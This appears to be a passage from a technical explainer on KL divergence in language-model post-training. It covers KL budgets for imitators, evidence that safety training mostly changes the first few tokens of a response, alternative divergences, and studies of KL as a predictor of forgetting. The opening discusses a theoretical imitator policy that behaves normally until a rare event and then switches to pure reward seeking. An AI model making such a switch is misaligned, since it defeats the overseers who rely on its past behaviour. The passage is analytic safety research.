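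The proof pairs every model in the mixture with a copy that behaves identically until the event and pursues maximum reward afterwards. If the copy's extra instructions take Δ bits, its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Both fit past data equally well, because the event has never happened. The imitator therefore gives at least that share of its probability to the switch, and a policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats. With 20 bits of extra instructions, the KL divergence would be at most 14 nats.

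More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which the researchers prove happens extremely slowly. A safe KL budget for such an imitator could therefore also grow only extremely slowly.

No real model performs this inference, which is not computable. The experiment also leaves part of the argument untested, because the theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple to describe, while the silent teacher's strategy is simple for other reasons, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment does support the claims that a model trained to predict text keeps some probability on simple behaviours that people rarely show, and that reinforcement learning can amplify them.

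One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, any policy within a given KL of this imitator is also within that KL of the people. How to approximate this imitator for a language model is an open question.

### Where in a response the KL falls

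Most of the silent teacher's KL came in the first few turns, and safety training can leave a similar pattern within a single response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model, and computed the KL between the base and chat versions' next-token distributions at each position in the answers. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

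The opening of a response has a large effect on the rest. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with one of five refusal phrases, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Training therefore only has to change the opening to make most responses safe. Qi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning then changes little beyond the opening, because the reward depends on the model's own responses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that training could correct.

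These per-token values don't sum to KL(π‖π₀), because the chain rule requires text sampled from the trained model and these answers came from elsewhere. They describe how the chat model would continue text it would rarely write. The comparison also covers all post-training, including supervised fine-tuning.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. Once a response has started as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly confidently, so the later tokens produce only small gradients. The paper measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

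The paper's proof makes a stronger assumption, that every later token has a probability above 1 − ε for a small ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities is then below C·√(2ε), where C limits how quickly the network's raw scores change with its weights. But the paper describes probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary text. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is no tighter than the bound that holds for every distribution. The measurements are therefore evidence for the general idea, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

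Little KL can accumulate at positions where the initial policy already agrees with the trained one. If training makes a token certain, that position adds −log π₀(token) to the KL, where π₀ is the initial policy. This is 3.9 nats for a token that the initial policy gave 2% probability, 0.7 for one at 50%, and 0.01 for one at 99%.

An early peak in KL can appear without any training. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with and without safety instructions in its prompt. They measured a symmetric KL, which combines both directions, on text the plain model had generated for 500 harmful examples. The KL spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. It was also higher than position alone explained on some tokens, such as "Sure", "Certainly" and formatting marks. Only the prompt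 differed, so the peak probably reflects where a response commits to answering or refusing, and preference training is only one way to produce it.

Training that rewards explicit reasoning can change how KL varies across token positions. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models that reason before answering for assessing in that reasoning whether a request was harmful. They report that the KL from the original model stayed high across token positions on safety data and low on general data. Their average at each position includes only responses long enough to reach it, so the values at the latest positions come from only the longest responses.

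A sustained KL could also come from a new format, because training began by teaching the models a fixed sequence of reasoning steps. A benchmark that scores the safety of the reasoning itself helps check whether more than the format changed. On this benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24.6 to 77.9. The same model trained with standard GRPO reached only 27.3, though its final answers scored 98.8 for safety.

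### What to plot beside KL

Plotting each prompt's KL from highest to lowest shows whether a few prompts account for most of the total. Reading the responses to the highest-KL prompts is often the quickest way to find out what changed. With only one response per prompt, though, much of the order is due to chance, and the top values will be too high. Estimating the KL of those prompts again from new responses corrects this.

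**Per-position KL.** If the responses are sampled from the trained model, it is easy to plot the running total of KL over token positions. A curve that climbs steeply and then flattens suggests a switch to a different kind of response. A straight line suggests a change spread evenly through the text. The plot should also show how many responses reach each position. Averaging blurs the steep part of the curve when the important decision comes at a different point in each response, as it may in long reasoning. Counting positions from a shared landmark, such as the start of the final answer, can help.

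The most informative addition to a KL measurement is the rate of each behaviour at each KL, measured on prompts chosen to elicit it. Drawing the two-outcome floor on the same chart shows how close the observed change is to the largest change the KL allows. Each test needs its own prompts and judge, and can detect changes only in behaviours someone thought to test. Rare behaviours also need many samples, because seeing none in 300 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

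### Other divergences

KL belongs to a family called f-divergences. In the definition that Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, use, one chooses a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and computes

D(π‖π₀) = average over responses y from π₀ of f( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ).

Choosing f(z) = z·log z gives KL(π‖π₀), and −log z gives KL(π₀‖π). Total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any behaviour, comes from |z − 1|/2, and the χ² divergence from (z − 1)². Each has its own two-outcome floor:

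| Change in a behaviour's rate | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) | Total variation | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 249 |
| 50% to 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 50% to 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

χ² stands out in the first row, where a behaviour has become 10,000 times as common and the other measures hardly register it. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed χ² in 2025 as an alternative to KL for limiting optimization, and a short calculation shows its appeal. For any score with standard deviation σ under π₀,

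gain ≤ σ·√χ².

The KL limit on reward requires light-tailed rewards, while the χ² limit requires only finite variance. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, training raised the frequency of a one-in-a-billion reward to 1% of responses. That change has a KL of only 0.15 nats but a χ² divergence of 100,000.

The same inequality limits the damage from an imperfect proxy. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations, and let c be their correlation over the initial policy's responses. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward can gain at most √((1 − c²)·χ²), so

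true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²) ] / c.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is negative, so a positive true gain is no longer guaranteed.

At the KLs typical of preference training, that guarantee is always weak, because χ² is at least e^KL − 1. At 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,000, so the upper limit on the gain is at least 148 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 from KL when rewards are Gaussian. χ² is also hard to estimate, because it equals the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the trained model's responses, minus 1, and a few responses with very large ratios can dominate that average. It is more useful for a yes-or-no behaviour, where you can calculate it from two rates, than for whole responses.

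In 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, a training penalty combining χ² with KL reduced overoptimization compared with KL alone. Wu and colleagues study how quickly a model learns when it collects comparisons as it trains, adding up how far it falls short of the best policy in each round. They prove that for a broad class of f-divergences, this total grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for KL. The class includes χ² plus KL but excludes plain χ² and total variation, and the proof assumes that the true reward function is among a finite set of candidates. Each penalty defines its own best policy, so the proof doesn't show which penalty produces better models.

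Total variation is easy to interpret and, because it never exceeds 1, easy to estimate. But it saturates quickly. If every response adopts a wording that the initial model used 1% of the time, total variation is at least 0.99, so any other changes can barely increase it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it makes a poor safety constraint. When a policy maximizes reward under a cap on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if π₀ perfectly copies the trusted people. A cap of 0.01 would let the policy spend 1% of its probability on an action that those people would never take, whereas any finite cap on KL(π‖π₀) would forbid that action.

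## Using KL to predict losses on other tasks

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can't test a model on everything it could do before, but they can measure KL on the training prompts with little extra work. If KL predicted forgetting, they could spot a damaging run without benchmarks. Three studies from September 2025 onwards tested this idea and got conflicting results.

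### One curve for two kinds of training

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, with different settings, on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. For SFT on maths and chemistry, they used only correct answers written by stronger models. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

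Finding out what controlled the size of the loss took far more runs, so the researchers switched to a small image-classification network. They first trained it to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Prompts in language tasks often have many correct responses too.

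Equally accurate policies can therefore be at very different distances from π₀. Suppose that π₀ gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% for a picture of a 4, and that any even digit counts as correct. One trained policy spreads nearly all its probability evenly over the five even digits, and another nearly always answers 0. Both give each remaining digit 0.1%, so both are right 99.5% of the time. KL(π₀‖π) is 2.0 nats for the first policy and 3.9 for the second.

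Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL in this direction, KL(π₀‖π), on prompts from the new task. When they plotted the loss on clothing against it, the reinforcement learning and SFT runs fell on a single curve, and a quadratic explained 96% of the variation. Two SFT runs with different arbitrary labels for the same digits also shared the curve. Other measures of change predicted the loss less well:

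| Measure | R² of a quadratic fit |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two versions) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the fit of forgetting against KL(π₀‖π) had an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, but they did not measure how much of it was noise.

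A shared curve doesn't prove that KL causes the loss, so the researchers also tried to lower the KL of SFT directly. For each image, they took the probabilities from π₀, removed the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. The result minimizes KL(q‖π₀) among all policies q that never make a parity error. (The paper describes the labels as minimizing KL(π₀‖q), but that is infinite for any q that rules out a digit with nonzero probability under π₀. Rescaling does minimize the part that stays finite.) SFT on labels drawn from this policy forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network on both tasks. In this setting at least, forgetting depended on the final policy and not on the training algorithm.

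Reinforcement learning probably stays closer to π₀ because it learns from the model's own responses. With a reward of 0 or 1, it makes correct answers more likely roughly in proportion to how often the model already gave them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, it converges to the policy with the lowest KL from π₀ among all fully correct policies. They acknowledge that neural networks don't in general meet these conditions. The theorem also concerns KL(π‖π₀), while the forgetting curve uses KL(π₀‖π).

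### Weaker relationships in later experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but KL was a poorer guide to how much. They trained models on instruction following, on general-knowledge questions, or on arithmetic puzzles that ask for a target number from a given list. They compared GRPO with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and with SFT on the initial model's own correct answers. For their two smallest models, they estimated KL(π₀‖π) from 100 examples. Each cell below gives the KL in nats, followed by the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks in percentage points:

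| Model and training task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
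| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The Pearson correlation between KL and accuracy loss is 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. A different curve would not help much, because the rank correlation is only 0.54. Much of the relationship comes from GRPO, which has the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row. Any other difference between GRPO and SFT would also correlate with forgetting. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with higher KL lost more accuracy in only two of the six rows.

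Padmanabhan and colleagues studied a different kind of training, in which a chat model learns new facts from documents and there is no reward. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), they trained models on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages or on 3,226 biomedical documents. They measured the average KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with the models' losses on instruction following and maths:

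| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news passages, higher KL correlated with more forgetting. On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations had the opposite sign. Each correlation is based on only six models, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

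### What could reconcile the results

KL values from different training tasks are not on a common scale. In Chen and colleagues' table, GRPO on arithmetic moved the Llama model 70.6 nats with no loss on other tasks, while SFT on general knowledge moved the Qwen model only 3.0 nats, yet it lost 14 points. Within the instruction-following runs, ranking the six models by KL gives the same order as ranking them by loss. Six runs are few, and the order matches less closely for the other two training tasks, but pooling the tasks clearly hides part of the relationship. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their small network on only one task.

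Luo and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect differences between tasks. They use Pinsker's inequality, introduced in the last section, to prove that the loss of average reward on an earlier task is at most

B · √(KL/2),

where B is the range of the reward and KL is KL(old‖new) over whole responses to the *earlier* task's prompts. KL on the new task's prompts doesn't appear in the formula. Training on arithmetic could change how a model writes out sums, and so produce a large KL there, while barely affecting its answers to chat questions. The formula is a guarantee and not a forecast. To ensure a loss below 5 points on a task scored from 0 to 1, the KL would have to stay below 0.005 nats.

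Shenfeld and colleagues trained their small network with 15 learning rates and several methods, for about 500 runs per method. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared variants of fine-tuning that mostly shared a learning rate, so their models probably covered a much narrower range of KL. A narrow range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. An R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. If the KLs varied only a third as much and the scatter stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.46. The losses also varied less on the biomedical documents, where five fine-tuning variants of the Qwen model lost 3 to 9 points on instruction following, compared with 5 to 17 on the news passages.

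With six models, an observed correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, and one of −0.55 has an interval from about −0.9 to 0.5, so either sign could be due to chance. The four biomedical results are also not independent, because each model's KL values appear in two of them.

Padmanabhan and colleagues averaged KL per token over documents that neither policy generated. Their values measure how differently the two policies predict the training text, which may have little to do with how they answer maths questions.

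The direction of KL is a less likely explanation. In the small network, KL(π‖π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(π₀‖π). Direction could matter more for language models, where KL(π₀‖π) becomes very large if the trained model no longer answers in the initial model's style. That may be why the KL is hundreds of nats in the SFT runs on arithmetic, and an average over 100 examples could be noisy at that scale.

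### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

If KL on the training prompts drove forgetting, penalizing it should help. The results are mixed:

- Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and with no penalty. Gains and losses were similar, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Most of their GRPO runs forgot so little that a penalty had almost nothing to prevent.
- Padmanabhan and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.1 to fine-tuning on the news passages. It cut the loss on instruction following from 8 points to 3 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the loss for Llama rose from 17 points to 20.
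- Luo and colleagues trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in succession, and here reinforcement learning did forget. With a variant of GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70% on each task just after learning it and 56% at the end of the sequence. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts made models of all three sizes learn less, without a consistent gain in final accuracy.

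KL could still predict forgetting even if penalizing it doesn't help, for instance if the penalty mainly removes harmless changes. But these results are a reason not to assume that a low KL on the training prompts protects performance on other tasks.

### What follows for preference training

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so applying it to RLHF is an inference. In the experiment closest to preference training, Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a direct alignment method whose loss doesn't include π₀, to train on pairs of correct and incorrect chemistry answers from other models. Like SFT, SimPO produced a larger KL and more forgetting than GRPO at the same accuracy. This suggests that direct alignment on other models' responses may cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. The result is weaker evidence about DPO, whose loss includes π₀, and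 the pairs were based on correctness instead of human preference.

The explanation for why reinforcement learning stays close to π₀ also fits reward models less well, because it relies on many responses earning the full reward. In the earlier example with three possible responses, suppose B and C both earned a reward of 1 and A earned 0. The nearest policy that always earns the full reward would keep B and C in their original proportions, at a KL of 1.2 nats. But a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. If C scores even slightly higher than B, the best policy without a penalty always answers C, at a KL of 3.0 nats. Learning from its own responses may slow a policy's progress towards that policy, but it doesn't make it stop earlier.

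KL also doesn't identify which skills are at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged skills that the models gained in post-training, such as instruction following, maths and coding. Across their tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Errors in the post-trained score inflate this correlation because both the gain and the loss are measured from it, but some of the changes were very large. Llama's instruction-following score rose from 16 to 85 in post-training, then fell by 17 points after fine-tuning on the news passages. Before preference training, a developer could therefore start by testing the skills taught in the previous training stage.

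RLHF can cause losses on other tasks. Lambert describes how the developers of InstructGPT tried to repair lower scores on public language benchmarks by adding a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to pretraining text. This amounts to reducing the KL from the distribution of that text to the policy. Their objective already penalized KL on the preference prompts, so the added term resembles Luo and colleagues' advice to limit change on the text where the old skills matter. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' benchmark scores but raised some of their largest models' scores, so a forecast fitted to one model size may fail for another.

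A direct test could reuse the series of policies that an overoptimization study already needs. For each policy, the experimenter would measure KL in both directions, on the preference prompts and on the prompts of each benchmark, and record the benchmark scores. The experimenter would then fit a curve of benchmark loss against KL for one method, such as PPO, and check whether it predicts the losses of models trained with another, such as DPO, at the same KL. If the curve works only within a single method, KL may predict forgetting no better than the number of training steps does. The benchmarks must also be large enough, because an accuracy of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2 points, which could hide a 3-point loss.
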